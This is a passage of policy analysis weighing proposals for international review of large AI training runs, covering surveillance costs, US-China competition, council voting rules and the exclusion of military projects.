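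Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips, training runs and researchers, but answer that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That is a good reply for people who expect superintelligence soon. Those who doubt it will see that surveillance is certain to increase, while the danger it is meant to prevent is uncertain. The ban on research needs the most intrusive checks, including interviews with thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of specialists. A review of large training runs doesn't need these checks, but it would let algorithms improve.

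Competition with rivals is the main political obstacle to prior review. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A 90-day review that applied only to American companies could therefore halve their lead. The delay might be shorter, since developers could prepare their chips and data during the review. If both countries reviewed their training runs for the same length of time, neither would fall behind because of the delay, although the leading country would give up the chance to extend its lead.

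A rival could also misuse the procedure. In the invented case, Country C asked for the training method, and it might vote against any run that helped a competitor. It would need the votes of five other council members to block a Tier III run, and it would have no vote in Tier II. These limits reduce the problem, but a group of allied states could still vote together to block a Tier III run.

Military projects create a larger gap. Trager and colleagues leave them out because they expect governments to agree on civilian rules sooner. That would let a government that feared losing its lead avoid review by moving a frontier run to its defence ministry, without changing the model. Including military runs would close the gap, but the United States and China would have to show foreign reviewers some of their most closely guarded work, which neither has offered to do.
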